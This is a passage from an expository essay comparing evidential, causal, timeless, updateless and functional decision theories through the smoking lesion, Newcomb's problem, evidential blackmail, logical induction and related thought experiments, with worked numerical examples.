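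Neal answers both with a story. Everyone once believed that smoking didn't cause cancer but was correlated with it, though at the time there was no correlation. Everyone wanted to smoke, but they wanted to avoid cancer much more. Some people smoked and others didn't. Later research found that a correlation had developed, and a trial that randomly assigned people to smoke or not found no difference in cancer rates. Interviews showed that smokers and non-smokers had the same beliefs and desires. The best explanation is that a lesion causes cancer and also inclines people towards a rule like CDT.

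The story avoids Ahmed's objection because everyone in it knows about the correlation. Neal replies to Eells that people who try hard to be rational still disagree about decision theory, so at least some of them are using the wrong rule.

In this version the agent has no tickle to notice, because everybody wants to smoke. She may believe her rule is the rational one, but so does everyone else about theirs, with or without the lesion. Deciding to smoke is therefore bad news, and EDT seems to recommend refraining. Neal still thinks she should smoke and offers a comparison. Suppose you noticed that people who make what you consider good decisions get cancer more often than people who make bad ones. You wouldn't expect to protect yourself by making a bad decision on purpose.

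Neal adds that an EDT agent would pay to find out whether she has the lesion, even though she would smoke whatever the result. This depends on what paying would be a sign of. Suppose only people who follow EDT would pay, and 10% of them have the lesion. For a test that costs *c* dollars, an EDT agent compares

Pay, then smoke: 1,000 − *c* − 100,000

Refrain without a test: −100,000

The EDT agent will pay up to $1,000 for information that won't change what she does next. A CDT agent smokes without paying. If half the people who paid had the lesion, paying would be bad news, and the EDT agent would prefer to skip the test and not smoke. Both choices are hard to defend, because each time she gives something up just to put herself in a group with better prospects.

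### From the lesion to Newcomb's problem

Neal's argument for taking both boxes starts with the lesion and has four stages: a lesion that affects desire, a lesion that affects the decision rule, an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, and Newcomb's problem itself. Neal defends CDT's answer at every stage and asks those who disagree to say at which stage they first reject it.

In the impersonal problem, the predictor makes one forecast for a whole population. If most people in a sample take one box, the predictor fills everyone's opaque box, and otherwise leaves them all empty. Suppose you know that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, and think both equally likely. If you see yourself as typical, taking one box is evidence that you live among one-boxers. Your probability that the box is full is then

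0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

If you take both boxes, the probability is 0.2, so EDT recommends one box. Now compare two towns of equal size, one of each kind:

| | Town with 80% one-boxers | Town with 20% one-boxers | Average over both towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers receive | $1,000,000 | $0 | $800,000 |
| Two-boxers receive | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $201,000 |

Two-boxers are $1,000 ahead in each town but far behind on average across the towns, because most of them live in the poor one. The gum statistics showed the same reversal. The "why ain'cha rich?" objection to two-boxing fails within a single town, because the two-boxers there are richer than the one-boxers.

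In the last stage, Neal describes a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, reading, diet and much else. The predictor uses some of these differences to forecast choices with 80% accuracy, but you don't know which ones. Neal argues that if you knew exactly how your choice was connected to the forecast, you would take both boxes, just as you would smoke if you knew whether you had the lesion. Since this is true of every possible connection, he concludes that you should take both boxes even if you don't know the actual one.

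Ahmed rejects this kind of inference because your choice is a sign of what is in the box before you learn the hidden fact, but not afterwards, which makes these different decisions. Assuming that the difference doesn't matter amounts to assuming that EDT is wrong. Ahmed is right that the inference can't refute EDT by itself. Neal instead relies on readers accepting the inference for the lesion and then finding no good reason to reject it in other cases. That is persuasive when the forecast depends on diet or religion, but less so when the predictor works out how you reason.

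Neal also asks what FDT should advise at each stage. It should recommend smoking in both lesion problems, since other people who share the agent's decision function don't affect her health. In the two Newcomb problems, Neal sees a dilemma. If FDT recommends taking both boxes against a predictor who uses categories, its followers end up poorer than one-boxers, which is the complaint its defenders make about CDT. If it recommends taking one box, the agent must imagine that the people whose past choices gave the predictor its data would also have chosen differently, which Neal calls "a rather extravagant hypothetical".

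An FDT agent can hardly reject the hypothetical, because Louie uses the same kind when he imagines every carrier of the gene changing together. Her best choice depends on how many of those people reason as she does. Suppose that in an impersonal problem 40% of the population run her computation, 30% always take one box and 30% always take both. If her computation returns "one box", 70% of people take one box and the opaque boxes are full. If it returns "both boxes", only 30% take one box and the opaque boxes are empty, so she should take one box. If only 10% run her computation and 60% always take both, the opaque boxes are empty whatever she does, so she should take both.

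So FDT can recommend either choice against a predictor who looks only at birthplaces, depending on where the statistics came from. This answers the dilemma, but it requires the agent to know how many strangers reason as she does.

### Robots that don't know their own goals

Demski tried to repair the lesion problem so that it would count against EDT even after the tickle defence. In the revised version, factories have made equal numbers of two kinds of robot. One kind loves smoking and gains 10 from it, while the other loses 1 from smoking because of the expense. A hunter uses a list of serial numbers to destroy every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes. Any robot that is destroyed loses 100.

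| | Hunter destroys the robot | Hunter leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | −90 | 10 |
| Smoke-lover refrains | −100 | 0 |
| Other robot smokes | −101 | −1 |
| Other robot refrains | −100 | 0 |

The robots use their goals to calculate what each act is worth, but the part of the robot that holds its beliefs has no access to those goals or to the calculation. A robot therefore has no "tickle", or felt urge, to notice before it acts, and it can learn what it wants only from what it does.

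Suppose the robots follow EDT and occasionally smoke at random. If smoke-lovers smoked often, nearly every smoker would be a smoke-lover, so smoking would be very bad news. If they smoked only by accident, smoking would be no evidence of being a smoke-lover, and they would want to smoke. They therefore smoke at an intermediate rate, at which a smoker has a 60% chance of being a smoke-lover and a non-smoker has a 50% chance. At that rate, the extra ten percentage points of risk exactly cancel the pleasure of 10.

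A reader calculated that if robots smoke by accident 1% of the time, EDT smoke-lovers smoke only about 1.5% of the time. CDT smoke-lovers always smoke, and they are better off by 10 because the hunter comes for them whether or not they smoke.

Demski had been inclined to think that EDT would need no causal reasoning if the agent chose a policy before learning anything. *Smoking Lesion Steelman* is evidence against this, because the robots are never in a position where they know less and could choose a policy. A UDT robot would smoke because the hunter's list doesn't depend on what the robot's algorithm returns. UDT therefore solves this problem entirely by treating the decision as the output of a computation, and its other change to older theories, choosing whole policies, doesn't help.

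Another reader used the same kind of robot to argue against CDT. In this version, a smoke-lover gains 10 by smoking if the hunter will destroy it and loses 90 if not, while refraining is always worth 0. The other robots never want to smoke. An EDT smoke-lover reasons that only a smoke-lover would choose to smoke, so if it smokes, the hunter will destroy it and smoking is worth 10. A CDT smoke-lover gives itself an even chance of being a smoke-lover. It values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40 and refrains, although it would have gained 10 by smoking.

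The reader blamed the design of the robots. The robots give some probability to not being smoke-lovers, but they judge that possibility by a smoke-lover's goals. If a robot judged each possibility by the goals it would have in that case, it would learn nothing hidden about itself from its calculation, and the two rules would agree.

Someone else defended the CDT robot with the example of a magic sword that rewards good people and makes evil people itch for the rest of their lives, arguing that a person who can't tell which they are should leave it alone. Demski thought the case against CDT was excellent and wanted a theory that could use the information without assuming that the agent's act controls its goals.

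Demski admits that nobody should build robots like these. They are useful mainly to illustrate an idea about why CDT might be needed. If an agent could condition on everything that goes into her decision, EDT and CDT would agree. Real agents can't, and CDT compensates by cutting the links that full self-knowledge would have made irrelevant. The idea fits the original smoking lesion problem well, but the case against CDT shows that cutting a link can also discard useful information.

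### Ranking rules by their effects

Sjölander argues that these disputes continue partly because people call one decision theory better than another without saying how they measure that. Sjölander measures a decision theory by the average utility that would result if a policy-maker made everyone follow it.

The paper ranks EDT, CDT and a new rule called personal decision theory (PDT). As the paper defines them, EDT and CDT use averages for the whole population. A PDT agent chooses the act she expects to be best for her in particular.

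The results assume, as before, that people have correct beliefs about the quantities their rules use, and also that a rule affects utility only through the acts it leads to. Three theorems follow:

- Everyone who follows EDT chooses the same act, and so does everyone who follows CDT.
- CDT does at least as well as any rule that makes everyone choose the same act, including EDT.
- PDT does at least as well as any rule at all.

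PDT can beat CDT. Suppose smoking is the better choice for 70% of people and refraining is better for the rest, and everyone gets 1 from their better choice and 0 from the worse. If everybody follows CDT, they all smoke and the average is 0.7, whereas if everybody follows PDT, each person makes the better choice and the average is 1.

PDT's success is less significant than it appears, because its followers have correct beliefs only if they know exactly what each act would bring them, including whether they would get cancer. With that knowledge, it is no surprise that they choose well. Sjölander also notes that it makes little sense to distinguish causal from evidential value for a single, completely described agent. The tickle defence rests on a similar idea, that enough self-knowledge removes the disagreement between EDT and CDT.

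The proof that CDT beats EDT also depends heavily on the measure. When everyone chooses the same act and the rule has no other effect, the policy-maker's average is the average utility that would result if everyone were made to perform that act. CDT, as defined here, maximizes that average. An evidential theorist could prefer to compare people who in fact follow each rule. If a lesion makes people follow CDT, those people get cancer more often, and EDT does better. Sjölander's measure seems better for someone deciding what to teach, because teaching people EDT wouldn't remove their lesions. But using it assumes that effects are what matter, so it won't persuade an evidential theorist who denies this.

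The EDT agents in the theorem also base their beliefs on the correlation in the population before the policy-maker intervenes. Once everyone follows EDT and refrains from smoking, that correlation no longer describes them. EDT agents who took this into account would smoke, for the reason Demski gives, and would do as well as followers of CDT.

### Where the arrows come from

TDT and UDT recommend smoking without relying on a tickle, but they require someone to supply a diagram or a world program. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an FDT agent can follow a single rule and both smoke and take one box because she represents "predictor-like things and lesion-like things differently". A critic can reply that whoever drew the diagram settled the answer, since adding or removing one arrow can reverse TDT's advice.

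This charge is partly right, because the rule can't correct a bad diagram. But an arrow is a claim about the world, and people can look for evidence for it. Experimenters could teach a randomly chosen group a different decision rule, then check whether a predictor's forecasts about them change and whether their lesions do. If only the forecasts change, this supports the usual diagrams.

The experiment can't detect every link that matters to TDT. If a scientist had assigned lesions before birth by predicting who would smoke, as in the altered gum case, teaching adults a new rule wouldn't change their lesions. We dismiss this possibility because we know roughly how lesions arise, and no scientist assigns them this way. A CDT agent relies on similar ordinary knowledge about the world when she decides that smoking doesn't cause the cancer.

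A UDT agent needs to be very sure of it, however. Let *w* be the prior weight she gives to worlds in which a prediction of her output determines the lesion, so that smokers get it 90% of the time and others 10%. In her other worlds, her output makes no difference to the lesion. Smoking is then better than refraining by

1,000 − *w* × 0.8 × 1,000,000

This is negative if *w* is more than 0.00125, or one in 800. A UDT agent with even slightly more doubt than that about the diagram refrains from smoking, while the same doubt doesn't affect a CDT agent. So UDT recommends smoking only if the agent is nearly certain what her algorithm influences, and the usual statement of the problem stipulates the answer.

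Some of TDT's success comes from self-knowledge, because the agent takes the initial state of its computation as given. If Louie knows which computation he runs, he already knows that he has the gene, and an EDT agent with the same knowledge would chew gum too. The rules differ only if he is unsure, in which case TDT still recommends chewing, while EDT may treat chewing as bad news.

The verdict of TDT and UDT on an ordinary lesion seems justified, since we have good independent reasons to draw the diagram as Yudkowsky does. The charge is more serious when the hidden common cause is a fact of logic. *Is EDT correct?*, a forum post, looks for a logical fact that influences both an agent's decision and something that ought to be unrelated to it. Its example is a law of physics that affects both gum-chewing and the number of planets. The unknown logical fact is how common that law is in the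 Solomonoff prior, a mathematically defined set of starting probabilities for possible worlds. The post's author thinks that the tickle defence defeats this example too.

Troll bridge may be a better one, since the hidden fault there is an inconsistency in PA. We can call the agent wrong not to cross only if we say that PA's consistency doesn't depend on what she does. Most people would draw the diagram that way, but no experiment can vary whether PA is consistent, and nobody has a general rule for placing arrows between mathematical facts.

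## What remains of the difference from evidential decision theory

TDT and UDT recommend smoking once someone has specified what depends on the agent's computation. A defender of EDT may suspect that EDT and UDT differ in little else. Two changes turn EDT into UDT, and making them one at a time shows what each contributes.

### Two changes to one rule

The first change is what the agent varies when she compares her options. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) divides facts into those downstream of a choice, which the choice influences, and those upstream, which it doesn't. As in the gum calculations, an EDT agent treats her act as evidence about upstream facts, while a CDT agent doesn't.

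Like CDT, FDT distinguishes what a choice affects from what it is merely evidence for, but FDT also counts whatever depends on the agent's decision procedure as affected. In Newcomb's problem, the forecast depends on that procedure, though the agent's physical act doesn't cause it. An FDT agent who takes one box is therefore not choosing an act for its news value, and Isaacs and Levinstein conclude that taking one box isn't in itself a sign of EDT's alleged fault.

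The second change is in when the agent uses her evidence: before she compares her options, as in EDT and TDT, or only after she has chosen a policy, as in UDT. Making each change separately gives four rules:

| | Updates, then chooses | Chooses a policy first |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on what she does | EDT | Updateless EDT |
| Sets the output of her computation | TDT | UDT |

An agent who follows updateless EDT judges each policy by how glad she would have been, before observing anything, to learn that she would follow it.

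A card game from Demski and Garrabrant shows the effect of the second change alone. Alice receives a High or a Low card with equal probability and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is High, and Alice loses *p*² dollars whichever card she has. Bob does best by stating the probability he actually believes, and he is good at working out how Alice thinks.

| Policy | Loss with Low | Loss with High | Average loss |
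|---|---|---|---|
| Show only Low | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Never show | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |

If Alice shows only Low cards, Bob knows that a hidden card is High. Her other two policies, always showing and showing only High, also lose 50 cents on average. An EDT agent who holds a Low card shows it and loses nothing, because she no longer gives any weight to the case where she holds a High one. An updateless EDT agent keeps the Low card hidden, and she reaches this choice by conditioning, without an intervention or a diagram. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the game is equivalent to counterfactual mugging.

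### Evidential blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein designed a problem in which EDT's advice is very expensive. An artificial agent that trades on the stock market has invested in a company whose chief executive is the subject of rumors. The agent gives a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the agent perfectly finds out whether there will be a scandal, and sends the agent a message asking for $100 million in exactly two cases:

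- There is no scandal, and the researcher predicts that the agent will pay if it gets the message.
- There is a scandal, and the researcher predicts that the agent won't pay.

The agent learns all this from the message, but not which case holds. The problem is also called XOR blackmail, after the logical "exclusive or", because exactly one of "there is a scandal" and "the agent pays" must be true.

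An EDT agent that has received the message reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, whereas if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays. But the payment does nothing to prevent a scandal, and the average losses of the two kinds of agent are far apart:

| | Scandal (0.4%) | No scandal (99.6%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that would pay | No message, loses $150 million | Message, loses $100 million | $100.2 million |
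| Agent that would refuse | Message, loses $150 million | No message, loses nothing | $0.6 million |

An agent that follows updateless EDT compares the two averages and refuses. Before any message arrives, its policy gives no evidence about the chief executive, so the chance of a scandal is 0.4% under either policy. For any chance *s* of a scandal, paying costs an extra (1 − *s*) × $100 million on average, so refusing is better unless a scandal is certain. An ordinary EDT agent would agree beforehand, and would pay up to $99.6 million to bind itself to refuse.

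Choosing early works here because the message creates the correlation between paying and the scandal. But in the lesion problem, if the lesion influences people's choices in a way they can't detect, the correlation between smoking and cancer exists before the agent observes anything. Conditioning on a policy of smoking then raises the probability of cancer as much as conditioning on the act does.

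The other change also defeats this blackmailer. Like a CDT agent, a TDT agent holds the probability of a scandal fixed while it compares its options, because the scandal doesn't depend on its computation. Paying therefore looks $100 million worse than refusing. According to Soares and Fallenstein, the tickle defence doesn't help EDT here. The researcher predicts the agent's final choice, so knowing its own desires doesn't tell the agent in advance what evidence its choice will provide.

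A defender of EDT can reply that among agents who *receive* the message, those who pay lose $100 million and those who refuse lose $150 million. The same dispute about whom to count arose over Schwarz's blackmailer. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* offers a more general defence of agents who update, arguing that the policies an agent would commit to in advance can differ from the acts it endorses when it has made no commitment. That position is consistent, but it is less attractive here than in counterfactual mugging, because an agent that pays this researcher gets nothing for the money in any possible world.

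*Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail* (Treutlein, 2017) considers the case where the researcher predicts the agent by simulating it. An agent that reads the message then can't tell whether it is the simulation, and Treutlein says this makes its reasoning "more updateless". Suppose the researcher always runs the simulation, so that the simulated agent reads the message whether or not there is a scandal. If the agent weights each possible world by the number of agents in it that read the message, paying costs about $100.1 million and refusing costs about $1.2 million. An EDT agent that cares about the real agent's money then refuses after all.

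### Paying for a better signal

David Lewis complained in 1981 that EDT recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news". Isaacs and Levinstein think evidential blackmail supports this charge, but they prefer an example without an exotic predictor. Kidnappers have tossed a fair coin in private. They will release John unharmed if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. While he waits, a lamp flashes twice. Each flash is red with probability 90% if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads, and otherwise green. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the lamp so that any later flash is certain to be red. The kidnappers erase his memory between the flashes. John now sees a red flash, and he is sure he would make the same choice both times.

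If John never pays, a red flash means a 90% chance of torture. If he is someone who pays, he may be seeing the second flash of a rigged lamp, or he may have seen green the first time. If he saw green first, the two flashes cancel out, and his chance of torture is only 50%. So conditional on paying, his overall probability of torture is between 50% and 90%. For example, it is about 87% if he weights each possibility by the number of red flashes he would see in it. EDT therefore tells him to pay, provided a probability of torture three percentage points lower is worth a dollar to him. Paying makes the lamp less informative but has no effect on the coin.

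Under CDT and FDT, John should keep his dollar. The same is true under updateless EDT, because before the first flash his chance of torture is 50% whichever policy he follows.

EDT's verdict depends on a disputed assumption about how John should reason when he doesn't know which flash he is seeing. Some philosophers hold that seeing red tells him only that at least one of the two flashes is red. On that view his probability of torture is about 84% whether or not he pays, and Isaacs and Levinstein accept that their argument then fails. For readers who object to the memory loss, they suggest a version in which John has a twin who is sure to make the same choices.

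Isaacs and Levinstein contrast this case with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the experimenters will reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays them $1. An EDT agent who sees the contents takes both boxes whatever they are. The predictor knows this, so an agent who doesn't pay will probably find the opaque box empty. The EDT agent therefore pays the dollar, takes one box, and probably gets the million. Isaacs and Levinstein find this less troubling because she pays to avoid a later choice that she already regrets, whereas John has no such choice to avoid. An agent who follows updateless EDT doesn't need to pay, because she can adopt the policy of taking one box whatever she sees.

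### Which change matters where

The table compares the four rules on the assumptions that the lesion influences the agent's choice in a way she can't detect, and that an agent who conditions does so on what she will physically do.

| Problem | EDT | Updateless EDT | TDT | UDT | Change that matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | One box | One box | One box | Neither |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a copy | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Neither |
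| Smoking lesion | Refrains | Refrains | Smokes | Smokes | What she varies |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuses | Pays | Refuses | Pays | When she uses evidence |
| High and Low cards | Shows Low | Hides it | Shows Low | Hides it | When she uses evidence |
| Two copies, two letters | May lose | Wins | May lose | Wins | When she uses evidence |
| Evidential blackmail | Pays | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Either is enough |
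| John and the lamp | Pays | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay | Either is enough |

These rules all give the same answer in Newcomb's problem. Among the problems where their answers differ, only the smoking lesion requires the agent to stop treating her act as ordinary evidence.

### What an updateless agent should condition on

The policies in the card game were easy to condition on because Alice considered them before she received a card. It is harder to define an agent who chooses one act at a time, as in UDT 1.0, without updating on her observation. As *Conditioning on Conditionals* (Garrabrant, 2017) explains, such an agent wants to condition on taking a certain action *given* what she has observed, but without conditioning on the observation itself.

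The obvious candidate is the material conditional, and it gives absurd results. Suppose a fair coin pays Alice $100 if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. After tails, she may throw away $1 for no reason, and her prior probability of doing so is 10%. The sentence "if the coin lands tails, I throw away $1" is equivalent to "the coin lands heads, or I throw away $1". Conditioning on it gives heads a probability of

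0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.91

Conditioning on "if the coin lands tails, I keep my dollar" gives

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.53

Throwing the dollar away therefore seems to be worth about $38, although nobody is predicting her choice and the coin has already landed. It looks better the less likely she thinks she is to do it.

Garrabrant argued for a particular way to interpret such conditions. The later post *The Happy Dance Problem* reports that the solution turned out not to be especially satisfying and that UDT is hard to define even for an agent with no uncertainty about mathematics.

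Alice could avoid the problem by conditioning on a statement about her own program, such as "S returns 'throw it away' on the input 'tails'". This statement is about code, so it is no evidence about the coin. But S is a fixed program, so the statement is mathematically true or false, and she has to assign it a probability without knowing which.

### When proofs give way to probabilities

Slepnev's agent searches for proofs instead of using such probabilities, so it can choose well only if it can prove what its options lead to. If its world involves real chance, or is too complex for it to fully analyze, it needs expected utilities. Soares and Fallenstein describe the natural extension, in which the agent evaluates each policy *conditional* on the logical fact that its algorithm outputs that policy. They warn that this could bring back many of EDT's difficulties.

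One difficulty is that EDT's formula divides by the probability of an action, which can be zero. The usual theory of probability assumes logical omniscience, meaning that an agent gives probability 1 to everything that follows logically from what it knows. If such an agent knows its own source code, it knows what it will do and gives every other action probability zero. Those actions then have no defined value, so the agent can't compare its options.

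If the agent has a little doubt about what it will do, the values exist but may be useless, as they were for the agent that always took the left-hand path. Suppose an agent always takes a $5 note instead of a $10 note, unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits, which happens once in a million times. A damaged agent takes the $10 and then needs repairs costing $100. Conditional on taking the $10, the agent is certainly damaged, so it compares

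Take the $5: 5

Take the $10: 10 − 100 = −90

The agent takes the $5. If it set the action by intervention, the risk of damage would remain one in a million, so taking the $10 would have an expected value of $9.9999. Soares and Fallenstein add that an agent that conditions on the better action would pay a significant sum to have itself reset.

Conditioning on the program's output instead of the physical act helps with the cosmic ray, which can change what the machine does but not what the program returns. But the same problem arises within mathematics. If the agent is nearly sure that its program returns "take the $5", the best explanation for a different output may be that something is wrong with its mathematics. In the troll bridge problem, this explanation leads the agent to choose badly.

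Designers can keep the probabilities of actions away from zero. Demski and Garrabrant mention a rule, related to the chicken rule, that makes an agent take a different action if it is too sure which one it will take. This is a form of exploration, so it has the limits described earlier.

Probabilities have one clear advantage over proofs. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when an agent that could change itself would keep its properties. Agents that must first prove that their future actions meet some standard run into Löb's theorem, because they can't in general prove that their own proofs are reliable. Agents that maximize expected utility don't face this obstacle, and the paper sketches basic positive results for them under several versions of UDT.

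### Logical induction

Dai's 2009 design left the "mathematical intuition" unspecified. The best-known proposal for specifying part of it is logical induction, a method Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016 for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements.

The method works like a market. Each sentence in a formal language has a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence is true. Every day the algorithm sets prices for the tickets, and these prices serve as the probabilities of the sentences. The prices are good if no trader who uses a feasible amount of computation can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm that meets this standard, but it is far too slow to use.

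Such a market learns from patterns as well as proofs. Long before anyone can calculate a distant digit of pi, the price of "this digit is 7" should be about 10 cents if nobody can find a pattern in the digits. The market also handles some kinds of self-reference. If a program does whatever the market prices as unlikely, prices for its behavior settle near the point where the program switches. An agent with probabilities like these isn't logically omniscient, so it can be unsure what its own program returns while it deliberates.

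But the prices give little information about actions the agent never takes. To correct a bad estimate of "if the agent goes right, it comes to harm", a trader has to bet on what happens when the agent goes right. If the agent goes left, everyone gets their money back, so nobody profits from correcting the estimate. Exploration makes some of these bets pay out. Learning mathematical probabilities gradually doesn't solve the troll bridge problem either.

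Logical induction also complicates the timing of the decision. An updateless agent is supposed to choose by its early beliefs, but it is unclear which day's prices it should use. Dai's problem with the digit of pi arises again, since late prices contain too much information and early ones too little. *The Happy Dance Problem* says that people have been trying to work out what logically updateless reasoning could be ever since the invention of logical induction.

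Demski and Garrabrant count this among the open problems and raise another. UDT makes sense only if the agent's earlier self could foresee every situation. A real agent is smaller than the world it lives in, so it sometimes has to think of new possibilities, and its earlier self had no policy for those.

### Is UDT a kind of EDT?

One can describe UDT as EDT with two changes. In Dai's formula, M(X, Y, E) is the probability of the histories E if the algorithm returns Y on input X. If we treat this as an ordinary conditional probability, the formula needs no new kind of counterfactual and differs from EDT's only in that the agent conditions on a mathematical fact and hasn't updated on X.

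This reading handles the smoking lesion well. A lesion may influence which program a person runs, or whether her body carries it out, but it can't influence what a given program S returns. So if an agent knows that her code is S and conditions on "S returns 'smoke'", she learns nothing about whether she has the lesion, and she smokes. The same reasoning applies to Louie's gum problem, because the output of his computation X is no evidence about who has the gene. The rules differ in the lesion row of the table only because updateless EDT conditions there on what the agent physically does.

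An agent who follows evidential decision theory also avoids having to decide which correlations are real dependence, a question for which nobody has a general rule. If her output is evidence about a colleague's choice, she counts that evidence, whatever the reason for the correlation.

The opposing view is that the "if" has to be a genuine logical counterfactual, because evidence about mathematics can mislead an agent in the same way as evidence about lesions. The main example is troll bridge, where refusing to cross is a mistake only if the consistency of PA doesn't depend on what the agent does. Conditional probability doesn't show whether one mathematical fact depends on another.

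Soares and Fallenstein lean towards this view, but they admit that little is known. If a deterministic program returned something other than what it does return, some law of logic would fail. They ask which law that would be, and what would happen to other programs and logical statements, but they aren't sure these questions have meaningful answers.

Demski and Garrabrant suggest why the answers look so easy to people who study these problems. A theorist who describes the five-and-ten problem and tries out different agents in it has already separated the agent from the rest of the world. She can see what each output would lead to by plugging in another agent. The agent has no such view of itself. Demski and Garrabrant take seriously the possibility that there are no correct counterfactuals and that agents simply invent them, but this wouldn't explain how people reliably take the $10.

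A theory can also agree with EDT in many cases without being a version of it. Armstrong says this about anthropic decision theory, which he developed for problems where an agent doesn't know which of several copies she is. It is closer to EDT than to CDT, but he gives it separate foundations.

The case for calling UDT a kind of EDT seems strong for every problem in the table but is weak for troll bridge and similar problems. In the table's problems, an agent who knows her own code can get UDT's answers by conditioning on its output. The disagreement is therefore about cases where an agent's output is evidence about some other mathematical fact that it shouldn't be able to influence. Such cases are much rarer than lesion problems, and nobody has a theory that handles them.

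### Conditioning on actions in a world that contains the agent

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) favors conditioning. It describes an idealized agent that considers many possible "universes", each a program that generates both the agent's observations and its actions. The agent is therefore uncertain about its own behavior in the same way as about everything else, and it updates on its actions as well as its observations.

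A small example shows how this leads to cooperation. Suppose an agent facing the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier considers four kinds of universe:

| What happens | Probability | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 40% | 2 |
| Both defect | 40% | 1 |
| Only the agent cooperates | 10% | 0 |
| Only the other player cooperates | 10% | 3 |

To evaluate cooperating, the agent keeps only the universes where it cooperates. The other player cooperates in 80% of these, so cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. In the universes where the agent defects, the other player cooperates 20% of the time, so defecting is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. Cooperating is worth more, so the agent cooperates. If it didn't treat its own action as evidence, it would give the other player a 50% chance of cooperating either way, value cooperating at 1 and defecting at 2, and defect.

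Meulemans and colleagues argue that the correlation in such a table isn't an arbitrary assumption. Their agent uses a version of the Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions. If two players each take 1,000 bits to describe separately, describing a universe with two unrelated players takes about 2,000 bits, while describing one where they share nearly all their code takes little more than 1,000. The prior therefore favors universes that contain similar agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under any such prior, an agent's beliefs about itself and its surroundings are linked, and that the link can be as strong as you like for a suitable choice of agent and surroundings.

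They say that this captures some of the core intuitions of FDT without logical counterfactuals. The agent asks which universe it is in and acts as if its choice decided the answer, without asking what would happen if a fixed program returned something it doesn't return. They consider interventions artificial for an agent that is part of the world it models, because nothing outside that world sets its action.

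The claim holds best for cooperation between similar agents. The framework still uses the kind of EDT in which an agent updates on its observations before choosing. Meulemans and colleagues leave aside FDT and a version of EDT that chooses policies, because these are hard to formalize in their setting. Such an updating agent, if it understood the evidential blackmailer, would apparently pay the $100 million, since every universe in which it receives the message and refuses contains a scandal. It would also refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging.

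The framework avoids division by zero by requiring the agent to give every action a nonzero probability after every possible history. This is easy to arrange, for example by including a universe in which everything happens at random. The malfunction problem is harder to solve. Meulemans and colleagues show that an agent can start out believing that departing from its usual behavior is strong evidence of living in a bad universe, so it never departs and never learns that it was wrong. For any fixed way of behaving, some set of starting beliefs makes that behavior look best.

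Random exploration can free the agent from this trap but can also lead it to disable itself. Meulemans and colleagues regard safe exploration as an open problem. Their agents also cannot be built exactly, and all of them must consult the same imaginary oracle for their predictions of one another to be consistent.
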